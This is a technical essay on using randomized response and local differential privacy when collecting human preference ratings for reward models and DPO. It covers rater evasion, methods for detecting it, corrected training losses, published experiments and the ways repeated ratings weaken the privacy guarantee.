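Randomized response can make more raters honest and still produce a worse estimate. Suppose that only raters who prefer B have anything to hide. Let d be the share of them who choose A when the collector asks directly, and r the share who ignore the coin and always send A. The direct estimate falls by dπ. Under randomized response, each evader removes p expected Bs, and the estimator divides by 2p − 1, so the estimate falls by rπp/(2p − 1). Randomized response therefore has less bias only if

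d/r > p/(2p − 1)

The right-hand side also equals e^ε/(e^ε − 1). At p = 0.75 it is 1.5, so using the coin must reduce the share of raters who hide their true answers by more than a third.

In the earlier example, a third of the raters who prefer B hid it when asked directly, and the estimate was 20%. If the coin reduces the share who hide it to a quarter, the estimate falls to 18.75%, which is less accurate even though more raters are honest. The coin improves the estimate only if fewer than 22% of those who prefer B still hide it.

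With stronger privacy, the hiding share must fall further, by a factor of 1.16 at ε = 2, 2.5 at ε = 0.5 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. A collector who lowers ε in response to distrust is assuming that raters will become honest enough to outweigh the formula's greater magnification of the remaining evasion.

The requirement is even stricter if raters who prefer A also refuse to send "B", as some respondents do in experiments. If the same share of both groups ignores the coin, each percentage point of evasion adds 0.8 points of bias at p = 0.75. Randomized response then has less bias than the direct question only if fewer than 12.5% of all raters evade. If software applies the coin, raters can evade only by entering false inputs, and any gain in honesty over the direct question (d > r) reduces the bias.

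A collector rarely knows d or r. *When to Protect* proposes a survey strategy that combines direct answers with crosswise-model answers and tests whether a topic needs a protected question, which is sensible to check first.

### Using two coins to detect evasion

One randomized question cannot reveal evasion. If a share θ of raters always send A and their preferences resemble everyone else's, the collector expects a share of Bs equal to

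(1 − θ)((2p − 1)π + 1 − p)

The collector observes only the share of messages that are Bs, but there are two unknowns, θ and π. If 36% of messages are Bs at p = 0.75, then 22% of raters may prefer B with nobody evading, 30% may prefer B with 10% evading, or 40% may prefer B with 20% evading. Adding raters would measure the 36% more precisely but would not distinguish these cases. Evasion becomes evident only if clearly fewer than 25% of messages are Bs, the minimum under full compliance.

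Clark and Desharnais (1998), in *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions*, obtained a second equation by splitting the respondents at random into two groups with different coins. The coin determines whether a respondent should answer truthfully or say "yes", and the probability of a forced "yes" might be 25% in one group and 75% in the other. Some respondents ignore the coin and always say "no". The researchers assume nothing about those respondents' true answers.

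The idea also works with Warner's coin. One half of the raters use p = 0.75 and the other half p = 0.25, so that the second coin reverses most answers. If 10% of raters always send A, each group produces these messages:

| Type of rater | Share of raters | "B" messages at p = 0.75 | "B" messages at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies and prefers B | 27% | 20.25% | 6.75% |
| Complies and prefers A | 63% | 15.75% | 47.25% |
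| Always sends A | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 36% | 54% |

If everyone complied, the two totals would add up to 100%, because any rater's chances of sending "B" with the two coins are p and 1 − p. Here they add up to 90%, so 10% of raters evade. The totals differ by 18 points, which is half the gap between the compliant raters who prefer A and those who prefer B, so that gap is 36 points. Together the two groups make up 90% of raters, so their shares are 63% and 27%.

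The collector still doesn't know what the evaders prefer. The true rate could be anywhere from 27%, if none of them prefer B, to 37%, if all of them do. With 5,000 raters in each group, the standard error is about one point for the evasion rate and for either end of this range. If evaders have the same preferences as everyone else, the rate is 27/90, or 30%, but nothing in the data supports that assumption. Clark and Desharnais warn against using the evasion rate to correct the estimate.

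They illustrate the warning with a simulated survey of 1,000 people, of whom 3.7% comply and have the sensitive trait and 9.9% evade. The method estimates these shares accurately, at 3.5% and 8.9%. But the true rate of the trait could be anywhere from 3.5% to 12.4%, because any number of the evaders could have it, and they call such data "hopelessly contaminated". When a preference is rare, an accurate estimate of evasion can show that the survey is unable to determine how common the preference is.

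Small amounts of evasion are hard to detect. With forced-response probabilities of 25% and 75%, a test with 1,000 respondents detects 10% evasion more than nine times out of ten, but even a test with 100,000 would miss 1% evasion one time in ten. With Warner's coin, a test with 1,000 raters also detects 10% evasion about nine times in ten. Splitting the sample loses no precision if everyone turns out to comply, because the collector can reverse the second group's messages and pool them with the first.

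Böckenholt, Barlas and van der Heijden (2009) point out in *Do randomized-response designs eliminate response biases?* that the method assumes evasion doesn't depend on the coin. That assumption is strong here because, at p = 0.25, the coin tells raters who prefer A to send "B" three times out of four, and more of them may refuse. If the true rate is 30%, and 5% of raters evade in the first group and 15% in the second, then "A" makes up 38% of answers in the first group and 51% in the second. The collector would calculate that 11% evade and that the true rate lies between 31.5% and 42.5%, a range that excludes the actual 30%.

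Warner's coin has another weakness that the forced-response version avoids. With p = 0.25, a "B" is evidence that the rater prefers *A*, so evaders who understand this will send "B" in the second group and "A" in the first. The shares of "B" answers are then 36% and 64%, and both groups give an estimate of 22%. Because the shares add up to 100%, the test detects no evasion, although the estimate is eight points too low. With forced response, "yes" is the riskier answer in each group, so even raters who understand the odds have a reason to evade in the same direction in both. A collector who expects statistically literate raters, such as its own engineers, should use forced response.

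### Evaders who do not all choose the same answer

The two-group test also fails if evaders split between the two answers. Suppose 10% of raters ignore the coin, half always sending A and half always sending B. The share of Bs is 41% in the first group and 59% in the second, so the sum is 100% and evasion appears to be zero. The estimate is 32%. Raters who pick an answer at random have the same effect.

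Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, give the general formula for a two-group version of the crosswise model. Random answering by a share γ of respondents shifts the estimate by γ(0.5 − π). With γ = 0.1 and π = 0.3, the shift is two percentage points, as in the example.

An uneven split is more misleading because the test then detects only part of the evasion. If 20% of raters evade and 60% of these send A, the shares of Bs are 40% and 56%. The collector finds 4% evasion, a fifth of the actual rate, and a narrow range for the true rate, from 32% to 36%. If evaders have the same preferences as everyone else, the true rate is 30%, which is outside that range.

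This matters more for ratings than for most surveys. In a survey on benefit fraud, "no" is clearly the safe answer. When raters compare two political answers, which one they fear being linked to may depend on whether their colleagues are conservative or progressive. An employee may think it safest to favour the company's own model, but the screen may not show which answer came from it. A tired contractor with nothing to hide may click without thinking.

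People can find an answer that looks safe even in a format designed to be neutral. In four crosswise surveys of elite athletes about doping, some respondents favoured "different" even though they could hardly have worked out whether that or "same" was the incriminating reply. The two-group design can detect this habit because it skews answers in one direction.

Sayed and colleagues measure random answering by adding a control question for which they know both the true answer and the outcome of the randomizing device, so they can tell whether each respondent replied correctly. Someone who answers at random is right half the time, so the share of random answerers is twice the error rate. For A/B ratings, the collector could show a pair with an obvious right answer and fix the coin's result in advance. If 10% of 1,000 raters answer at random, the standard error of the estimated share is about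 1.4 percentage points. It rises to about 5.7 points if the collector uses the same kind of pair but doesn't know how each coin landed.

In the example, random answering contributes 5 points to the 32%, so the corrected rate is (0.32 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.30. This correction assumes that people answer the control question as carelessly as the sensitive one. Like any factual question, the control question also cannot detect false answers given out of fear. Fixing the coin is risky too, because raters who discover that the collector secretly controls it on some items will wonder about the others.

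The choice of control question also matters. The athletes had to say whether they were licensed. All of them were, but some apparently didn't know it, because sports associations often arrange the licence. In the survey with 354 athletes, doubling the error rate on this question would have implied that 25% answered at random. After allowing for athletes who didn't know they were licensed, Sayed and colleagues arrived at 7%. Their estimate of the doping rate fell from 16.6% without corrections to 13.0% after correcting for the "different" habit, and to 9.8% after also correcting for random answers. No one knows the true rate in that group, so no one can say which estimate is closest.

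### Looking for evasion across several questions

A second way to get more equations is to ask several sensitive questions, with a fresh coin for each. People who always give the safe answer then increase the share of raters whose answers are all safe. If raters judge four political pairs, 30% prefer B on each, and their four preferences are unrelated, a compliant rater sends four As with a probability of 0.6⁴, or 13%. If 10% of raters always answer A, the share who send four As rises to 22%. The *self-protective "no" model* estimates the evasion rate from this excess and corrects the preference rates for it.

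Böckenholt and colleagues applied such models to two Dutch surveys of people on disability benefits, with 1,308 respondents in 2000 and 1,760 in 2002. Each survey asked four questions about breaking the rules, such as whether respondents had pretended to be in poorer health at a check. Only models that allowed for evasion fitted the data well. The estimated share of respondents who always gave the safe answer was about 13%, and the corrected rates of rule-breaking were almost twice the uncorrected ones.

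A different explanation fits the same data about equally well. Perhaps 17% of respondents told the truth when instructed to and refused only to give a false incriminating answer. When few people have the trait, the answers of people avoiding a false confession look nearly identical to those of people hiding the trait. If people were hiding it, even the corrected rates may be too low.

The model requires three assumptions that the two-group method doesn't. Evaders must give the safe answer to every question, so every question must have one. To get a single corrected rate, the researcher must also assume something about the evaders' true answers, usually that they resemble everyone else's. Finally, the model must correctly describe how true answers to different questions are correlated, because an honest rater who consistently prefers A also sends many As.

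Even a small mistake in this last assumption can cause errors. Suppose 30% of raters prefer the sensitive answer on one pair, 40% on another and 10% on both, while 20% evade and p is 0.8. If the preferences were unrelated, 12% would prefer the sensitive answer on both pairs. A model that assumes they are unrelated estimates evasion at 16.4% instead of 20%, and the two preference rates at 27% and 37% instead of 30% and 40%. Asking a third question lets the researcher replace this assumption with a weaker one.

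Some surveys ask whether people have ever done something and whether they have done it in the past year. Nobody can truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and this fact supplies the extra equation. A Dutch survey asked 2,269 male gym users both questions about anabolic steroids. The estimated evasion rate was 4.6%, which was not significantly different from zero. Adding a question about another class of muscle-building drugs to the analysis gave an estimate of 6.4%, which was significant. A survey of 1,050 Dutch elite athletes asked one pair of questions about steroids and another pair about blood manipulation, and the estimate was 7.1%.

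These percentages are not shares of false messages, because evaders often send the same answer they would have sent by following the coin. Of the 1,000 evaders in this section's first example, only 400 sent an "A" when they should have sent a "B".

The table shows roughly how many respondents this design needs to detect evasion four times out of five, when the chance of sending the true answer is 5/6 and 90% of people don't have the trait.

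| True evasion rate | One pair of questions | Two pairs of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 800 |

Contractors rate far more than four pairs, which seems to suit this method well, but enough ratings would also expose individual evaders. At p = 0.75, a compliant rater who prefers A in all of 20 sensitive pairs has only a 0.3% chance of sending 20 As. The collector would be almost certain that someone who sent 20 As had ignored the coin, and could hold that against them. Raters who realize this will mix in a few Bs. Their messages then no longer fit the model's description of an evader, and the collector again has to deal with evaders who split between the answers.

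### Paying raters to tell the truth

Paying raters for honest answers might prevent the damage that detection can only measure. The experiment at the University of Pittsburgh paid a bonus for truthful answers, which was possible only because the computer had the true answers. *Peer prediction* sets payments without the true answers, by comparing each rating with those of other raters.

Paying raters the same amount for any match would reward false answers. A rater who prefers B but thinks only 30% of the others will choose it expects to earn more by choosing A. A better scheme pays more for agreeing on the rarer answer. Each match pays c divided by the share of raters the collector expects to give that answer.

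This can reward honesty if raters treat their own preference as a clue to what others think. Suppose raters are unsure whether 20% or 40% of the group prefer B and consider both equally likely. Someone who prefers B will then consider the 40% figure more likely, and will put the chance that another rater prefers B at 33.3% instead of 30%. In a direct poll, this rater expects to earn 0.333c/0.3, or 1.11c, by choosing B, and 0.667c/0.7, or 0.95c, by choosing A. Honesty therefore pays this rater an extra 0.16c, and pays someone who prefers A an extra 0.07c.

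If software randomizes both raters' answers, the extra payment for entering B honestly falls by a factor of 4.6, to 0.035c, at ε = ln 3, and by a factor of about 20, to 0.008c, at ε = 0.5. The coin increases the number of raters needed by the same factors.

The coin reduces fear by the same factor, though. Under the earlier model, in which a rater's loss is proportional to the collector's suspicion, entering A instead of B lowers expected suspicion by 100 points in a direct poll but by only 22 points when software applies the coin at p = 0.75. The two effects cancel out, so the same condition holds at every ε. For a rater who places no value on honesty, c must be at least 6.3 times s, where s is what the rater would lose if the collector went from being certain that the rater prefers A to being certain that the rater prefers B.

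That is expensive. An honest rater earns about c per rating, so if exposure would cost them one dollar, the collector has to pay more than six dollars for each rating. A contractor who fears losing an account would need far more. Raters who dislike lying would need less, because that dislike already offsets part of what exposure would cost them. The collector could save money by deducting a fixed amount from every payment, but then honest raters whose answers don't match would owe it money.

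Payments also work badly with a coin that raters can override. To someone who prefers B, sending "B" is worth 1.04c and sending "A" 0.97c, even when the coin dictates "A", so the scheme rewards raters for ignoring the coin and sending their true preference. If all 10,000 did so, 30% of the messages would be "B", and the estimator would estimate that only 10% of raters prefer B.

Everyone entering A, the safe answer, can be as stable an outcome as everyone being honest. If all raters do this and software flips the answers at p = 0.75, no one gains by switching to B. Each rater earns 1.09c on average, compared with 1.01c if all are honest. The collector could remove that advantage by basing payments on the shares of each answer it actually receives. But a rater surrounded by others who enter A would then have no financial reason to enter B, so a frightened rater would still enter A.

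The scheme also requires the collector to link each message to an account it can pay, and raters must trust the collector to calculate the payments fairly. The scheme therefore suits careless raters better than frightened ones. A rater who has nothing to fear and clicks at random may need only a small reward to read both answers.

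## Training reward models on randomized ratings

A developer training an AI system usually needs a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer when nobody has rated the pair, and rarely needs the preference rate for one particular pair. It has thousands of prompts, often with only one rating per pair. The debiased estimator gives impossible results for a single rating. At p = 0.75, it puts the preference rate at 150% after a "B" and at −50% after an "A". But training averages over many ratings, so the same correction can work inside the training procedure.

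### From preferences to rewards

Most reward models use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(B preferred) = σ(u), where u = r(B) − r(A) and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The *logit*, ln(π/(1 − π)), converts a preference rate π back into a reward difference. A rate of 30% for B corresponds to a difference of −0.85, a rate of 50% to zero, and a rate of 90% to 2.20. The model assigns each answer one reward for all raters, so it treats a group in which 30% prefer B the same as a single rater who picks B 30% of the time.

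Training looks for the rewards that make the observed ratings most likely. If y is 1 when the rater prefers B and 0 when the rater prefers A, each rating adds a *log loss* of

−y ln σ(u) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(u))

and the developer adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the AI system on the ratings without a separate reward model. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give a short derivation. Developers usually want high rewards without moving too far from a starting model, and a parameter β sets the balance. Let m₀(a) be the probability that the starting model gives answer a. The best model under this trade-off gives it with a probability m(a) proportional to m₀(a)e^(r(a)/β). Solving for the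 reward yields β ln(m(a)/m₀(a)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between A and B:

u = β ln(m(B)/m₀(B)) − β ln(m(A)/m₀(A))

DPO puts this u into the same log loss and trains the language model directly, so any correction that works for the log loss works for both methods.

### Training on the noisy labels as they are

If the developer ignores the coin and trains on the messages as if they were true answers, the model learns reward differences that are too close to zero. At p = 0.75, a preference rate of 30% produces 40% Bs, and the model learns a difference of −0.41 instead of −0.85. A rate of 90% produces 70% Bs and a difference of 0.85 instead of 2.20, and a rate of 99% gives 1.07 instead of 4.60. The share of Bs always lies between 1 − p and p, so no learned difference can exceed ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals ε.

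A model trained without correcting for the coin still ranks the two answers correctly. For preferences near 50%, the coin roughly halves every reward difference. This has the same effect on the trained system as doubling β, so developers can offset it when they tune β. But strong preferences shrink more than weak ones, so the model can hardly distinguish an answer that 90% of people prefer from one that 99% prefer.

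### The corrected loss

Since ln σ(u) − ln(1 − σ(u)) = u, the log loss simplifies to

−ln(1 − σ(u)) − yu

The label y now appears only once, multiplied by u. The developer doesn't have y, only the message z, which is 1 for "B" and 0 for "A". Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, replace y with

(z + σ(ε) − 1)c(ε), where c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

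This is the debiased estimator applied to a single message, because σ(ε) = p and c(ε) = 1/(2p − 1). The corrected label therefore equals y on average over the coin's flips. Since the loss is linear in the label, the corrected loss equals the noise-free loss, −ln(1 − σ(u)) − yu, on average.

This holds for every u, and so for every setting of the model. In the running example, the corrected labels average 0.3, so the loss is lowest where σ(u) = 0.3, the true preference rate. As when estimating a single rate, the correction doesn't remove the raters' own errors.

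Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan had already used a similar loss, with different scaling, in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*. In 2024 Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied it to DPO for labels that flip at random with a known probability, which is mathematically the same problem as randomized response. They proved only that the trained system's shortfall shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of ratings. Zhou and colleagues proved a faster rate, n^(−1/2), for a simple class of models. Collecting sixteen times as many ratings would halve the first bound and quarter the second. The open-source library TRL includes the corrected DPO loss as a setting called "robust".

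### How the error grows

Zhou and colleagues' guarantees cover rewards that are weighted sums of d fixed features of the prompt and answer. They allow someone to inspect the data and alter a share α of the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated weights is at most

- K × (c(ε)√((d + ln(1/δ))/n) + √α) if the changes come before the coin
- K × (c(ε)√((d + ln(1/δ))/n) + c(ε)√α) if they come after it

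Both lines omit a stabilizing term that the developer can shrink as the data grow. The first term in each bracket is sampling error, which the coin multiplies by c(ε) and more ratings reduce. The second is error from false labels, which more data cannot remove. The first line applies when raters give the coin a false input, and the second when they ignore the coin. In the second line, the false-label error is also multiplied by c(ε), much as it is for a single rate. If the data cover every combination of features well, α replaces √α.

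These are worst-case bounds with an unknown constant in K, so they show how the error scales but not how large it will be. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive measure of the information lost. In its analysis, n randomized ratings are about as informative as n/c(ε)² truthful ones, the same ratio as for a single, evenly split pair. The factor c(ε) is 2 at ε = ln 3, about 4 at ε = 0.5 and about 20 at ε = 0.1, so 10,000 randomized ratings are equivalent to about 2,500, 600 and 25 truthful ones.

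### Tests with small language models

To test the loss on a neural network, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 1,697 financial prompts, each with a low-risk answer, which always counted as preferred, and a high-risk answer. They trained GPT2-large, a small language model from 2019, on the low-risk answers, then applied DPO to 85% of the pairs after randomizing the labels. They used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to judge how often the trained model gave better answers than the starting model. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

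| ε | False labels | Loss | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | Corrected | 59.0% ± 4.7 |
| 0.1 | None | Ordinary | 55.4% ± 1.1 |
| 0.5 | None | Corrected | 65.8% ± 5.6 |
| 0.5 | None | Ordinary | 60.4% ± 3.0 |
| 1 | 10%, before the coin | Corrected | 69.6% ± 5.1 |
| 1 | 10%, after the coin | Corrected | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 10%, before the coin | Corrected | 64.4% ± 2.8 |
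| 0.5 | 10%, after the coin | Corrected | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

Every difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but with five runs each, only the last is large compared with its uncertainty (5.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.7). The simulation also shows the effect of order. At ε = 0.5, about 40% of all labels are wrong when the false labels come before the coin, and 44% are wrong when they come after it.

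The task was easy because every pair follows the same rule, that the cautious answer wins. At ε = 0.1 the coin flips 47.5% of labels, and by Wu and colleagues' measure the roughly 1,440 training pairs are worth fewer than four truthful ones. The model could still improve because correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about 72 on average, which gives a weak signal of a single rule. That margin would be far too small to learn what people prefer on hundreds of unrelated political questions.

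Wu and colleagues instead used 38,821 human comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. They randomized the labels, trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, and used it to train a chatbot of the same size.

| Training | Truthful ratings the data are worth | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no preference data | – | 53.8% |
| Randomized labels, ε = 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Randomized labels, ε = 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
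| Randomized labels, ε = 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| DPO on the true labels | 38,821 | 70.4% |

At ε = 0.1 the ratings were useless. The gain at ε = 0.5 is about one standard error if the win rates cover all 2,313 test examples, so it could be chance. The gap between the last two rows may reflect differences between the methods as well as the privacy protection at ε = 2. The private method lowers each reward according to its uncertainty and trains the chatbot with reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues didn't report running it on true labels.

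In both experiments, software flipped existing labels. The results therefore show how much harm the noise does, but not whether raters would answer more honestly if their ratings were randomized.

### Alternatives to the corrected loss

Another way to deal with the coin is to build it into the model's prediction and leave the labels alone. If the model thinks that people prefer B with probability σ(u), it should expect a "B" message with probability

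(2p − 1)σ(u) + (1 − p)

The developer then uses ordinary maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the received messages most likely. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan first tried this method, but switched to a corrected loss because they could prove only a slower rate for maximum likelihood. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2026) show that maximum likelihood achieves a near-optimal rate, with the same factor c(ε), so the slower rate was a limitation of the earlier proof. Their result isn't limited to rewards that are weighted sums of features. They also prove a similar bound for online training, in which users keep rating new answers as the system learns.

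When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the corrected loss is still convex (bowl-shaped), because its curvature doesn't depend on the labels. Maximum likelihood loses this convexity, but its loss for one message can never exceed ln(1/(1 − p)), or 1.39 at p = 0.75, which limits the effect of a single surprising message.

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third option, a squared-error loss that compares 2σ(u) − 1 with c(ε) for a "B" and with −c(ε) for an "A". At p = 0.75 these targets are 2 and −2. With 40% Bs they average −0.4. Setting 2σ(u) − 1 to that average gives σ(u) = 0.3, so this loss also recovers the correct rate.

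Weng and colleagues reduce the false-label term in the squared error from √α to α when labels change before the coin, and from √(c(ε)α) to c(ε)α when they change after it. If 1% of labels change after the coin at ε = 0.5, the term falls from 0.20 to 0.04. Known limits for simpler problems imply that no method can improve on this scaling. But while Zhou, Wu and Orabona let an adversary choose which labels to alter, Weng and colleagues assume that each label has the same independent chance of coming from a bad source. Their assumption fits frightened raters who always send A better than it fits an organized attack.

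The choice of loss seems to matter little in practice. Weng and colleagues compared all three on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe chatbot answers, using GPT2-large at ε = 0.5. Win rates over the starting model were 61.5% for maximum likelihood, 62.0% for the corrected loss and 61.6% for the squared error, with standard deviations of two to three points. This is unsurprising because, for a single pair, all three losses reach their minimum at the same reward if the estimated rate is between 0 and 1.

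Wu and colleagues also prove a faster rate, with a shortfall proportional to c(ε)²/n instead of c(ε)/√n when ε is small. But the faster rate applies to the trained system's reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, while the slower rate applies to the reward alone. The faster rate helps a developer who cares about that combined score, but it doesn't mean the same ratings contain more information.

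### Why an unbiased loss does not give an unbiased reward

The corrected loss has the right average at every u. The reward that the developer ends up with is the u at which the loss happens to be lowest, and averaging those low points over many repetitions doesn't give the low point of the average loss. For a single pair the reward difference is

û = ln(π̂/(1 − π̂))

The estimated rate π̂ is unbiased, but the logit is a curve, so û is not.

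Suppose 100 raters judge a pair, with a true rate of 90% for B and p = 0.75. The collector should expect 70 Bs. If it receives 75 or more, which happens about one time in six, the estimated rate is 1 or higher and has no finite logit. With truthful direct answers, this would happen only if all 100 raters preferred B, which has a chance of about 1 in 38,000.

The average reward then depends on how the developer handles those samples. The true difference is 2.20. Discarding the impossible estimates gives an average of 2.13, replacing them with a rate of 99% gives 2.54, and replacing them with 99.9% gives 2.91. The data do not favour any of these choices over the others.

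With 1,000 raters, impossible estimates almost disappear, but the average difference is still about 0.05 too high. The logit gets steeper towards both ends of the scale, so an error away from 50% changes the reward more than an equal error towards 50%. Noise therefore tends to exaggerate preferences after the correction, whereas ignoring the coin understates them.

The steepness also explains part of the constant K in the error bounds. A one-percentage-point error in the preference rate changes the reward difference by 0.04 near 50%, 0.11 near 90% and about 1 near 99%. K includes the multiplier that converts preference-rate errors into reward errors, evaluated at B, the largest reward difference the model allows. This multiplier is 2 + e^B + e^(−B), which is about 101 for a model that allows preference rates of up to 99%, compared with 4 at 50%.

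If the corrected estimate of a preference rate is above 1 or below 0, the training loss has no minimum. Suppose 80 of the 100 messages are Bs. The corrected labels average 1.1, and the loss is −ln(1 − σ(u)) − 1.1u. For large u the first term is close to u, so the loss falls by about 0.1 for each added unit of reward, without limit. A large network with one rating per pair could have this problem on every pair, because each corrected label is either 1.5 or −0.5. The maximum-likelihood and squared-error losses can't fall without limit, but they also push the predicted rate towards 1.

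Developers therefore have to limit the rewards. Zhou, Wu and Orabona capped the size of the weights in their theory and made only one pass through the data in their DPO runs. Wu and colleagues clipped rewards to between −5 and 5. Each limit keeps rewards from growing without bound but adds some bias.

Pooling across comparisons helps more, because a feature that appears in thousands of them, such as politeness, gets a stable weight even though each label is very noisy. If sensitive prompts are rare, the model has little to pool. A developer who wants to average preferences over a few such prompts should average the estimated rates, which are unbiased, and then convert the result into a reward.

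### Randomized labels from the World Values Survey

The most recent study uses genuinely sensitive data. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained language models to predict answers to the World Values Survey, which covers politics, religion, gender and similar subjects in many countries. They had an AI model reword each of 94 questions 20 times, then used 1,500 of the resulting prompts for training and 380 for testing.

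Qi and colleagues labelled each prompt with the median answer of all respondents in a group, then randomized that label. They compared this with two other methods. The *exponential mechanism* draws a label at random, favouring the answers that more respondents gave. *DP-SGD* leaves the labels unchanged and adds noise to the training updates. The table shows each method's best result with Qwen3.5-9B. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual label, as a fraction of the scale.

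| Method | Lowest error | ε at that error |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0917 | – |
| Randomized response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | 513 |

At ε = 16, randomized response changes a four-option label about once in three million times, so the 1,500 training labels were almost certainly all unchanged. Its slight apparent advantage over no privacy, the difference between 0.0891 and 0.0917, must therefore come from something else, such as chance variation between training runs. Qi and colleagues mention, for a similar result with a Llama model, that they ran each experiment only once.

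An ε this large gives a rater practically no privacy guarantee. Even a smaller ε would not help a distrustful rater, because someone has to collect everyone's true answers to calculate the median before the coin is flipped. Qi and colleagues want to protect against an outsider who obtains the trained model, and they trust whoever collects the data. Cho and Sun also trust the collector when they add noise during reward training to protect prompts and answers as well as ratings.

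Taking the median first also discards most of the information a preference study is meant to collect. In the running example, the median answer is A, so the preferences of the 3,000 raters who prefer B are lost before randomization. The procedure randomizes each rewording of a question separately, so the same label can be randomized 20 times. Even at a small ε, the most common of the 20 results would often reveal the original label.

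A second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of how people in different countries answered multiple-choice opinion questions. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers sampled from these national distributions, including minority answers, and then compared the model's distribution of answers with the human one. They calculated similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon measure of difference, and distance as half the sum of the absolute gaps between the two distributions.

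| Training | Chance that the coin keeps an answer (four options) | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.686 | 0.372 |
| Randomized, ε = 1 | 47.5% | 0.748 | 0.293 |
| Randomized, ε = 5 | 98.0% | 0.836 | 0.189 |
| Randomized, ε = 10 | 99.99% | 0.846 | 0.178 |
| Randomized, ε = 20 | Practically 100% | 0.843 | 0.182 |
| True answers | 100% | 0.843 | 0.182 |

No respondent used a coin here either, so the table shows only the harm done by noise. At ε = 10 and 20 there is almost no noise. The result at ε = 1 is more interesting, because the model still learned something even though randomization had changed more than half of the answers.

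Qi and colleagues note that strong privacy better preserved the diversity of answers. Models trained with a large ε (weak privacy) gave their most likely option an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for humans. Under strong privacy, the average was below 0.51. But randomization pushes answers toward an even split whatever people think. With four options at ε = 1, it turns a 58% share into 35%. Qi and colleagues trained on the noisy answers without accounting for this, so a corrected loss might have reversed part of the drop in similarity from 0.843 to 0.748.

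## Where the privacy guarantee falls short for feedback data

The ε guarantee covers a single message, but raters rarely send only one. A contractor may rate hundreds of pairs, a rating often comes with text, and the collector usually writes the software that randomizes the answers. Each of these can expose a preference that randomization was supposed to hide.

### Many ratings from one person

Suppose a contractor compares 20 pairs of answers to political prompts and always prefers the answer with the same leaning. At p = 0.75, about 15 of the messages will favour that leaning and 5 will oppose it. Each message in favour multiplies the collector's odds that the contractor prefers that leaning by 3, and each message against divides them by 3. A collector who began with even odds between the two leanings therefore ends with odds of 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

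Ma and Wang (2021), in *Randomized Response Mechanisms for Differential Privacy Data Analysis*, state the general rule, called *sequential composition*, that the ε values of separate messages from one person add up. Twenty messages at ln 3 have a total ε of about 22. In the worst case, when all 20 messages agree, the odds could change by a factor of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion.

Less consistent raters also reveal their preferences, but over more pairs. Over 20 pairs, someone who takes one side 80% of the time will typically send 13 messages for it and 7 against. Those messages multiply the odds that the rater favors that side, rather than the other side equally often, by only 41. After 200 pairs, the factor is typically above 10^16.

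Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023), in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, tested this kind of inference on a scheme in Apple's phones and computers. The devices randomized data on emojis and visited websites before sending it to Apple, with ε = 4 for each emoji report, ε = 8 for each website report and no limit on the total. The researchers simulated an attacker who sorts 60 news sites into five groups by political leaning and guesses which group a user reads most.

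After 90 daily reports, the attacker guessed correctly 91% of the time for simulated users who made a fifth of their visits to those sites and chose one leaning for 83% of those visits. For users who read more evenly across the spectrum, the attacker was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The most partisan users, who may have the most to hide, were therefore the easiest to expose. The attacker could also tell which guesses were likely to be right. Because the users were synthetic, the results don't show how many real people were at risk. The attacker can also sort the same reports by another trait. Similarly, a collector of ratings could look for political views this year and religious ones next year.

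Apple says it discards identifiers when the reports arrive, which would prevent anyone from linking the reports. Gadotti and colleagues object that users have to trust Apple to do this, even though local privacy is supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

A collector can instead promise a total ε for each rater. The table shows the effect of this if 10,000 raters each judge the same 200 pairs and 30% of them prefer B in each pair.

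| What each rater sends | Total ε | Standard error for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ratings at ε = ln 3 each | 220 | 1 point |
| 200 ratings that share a total of ln 3 | 1.1 | 182 points |
| One rating, chosen at random, at ε = ln 3 | 1.1 | 14 points |

Splitting the budget gives each rating an ε of about 0.0055 and makes the variance per pair about 158,000 times that of truthful direct answers. If each person sends only one rating, the variance is about 900 times that of direct answers, mostly because each pair receives only 50 messages. The software must choose which rating to send without regard to the answers, or the choice would reveal something about them.

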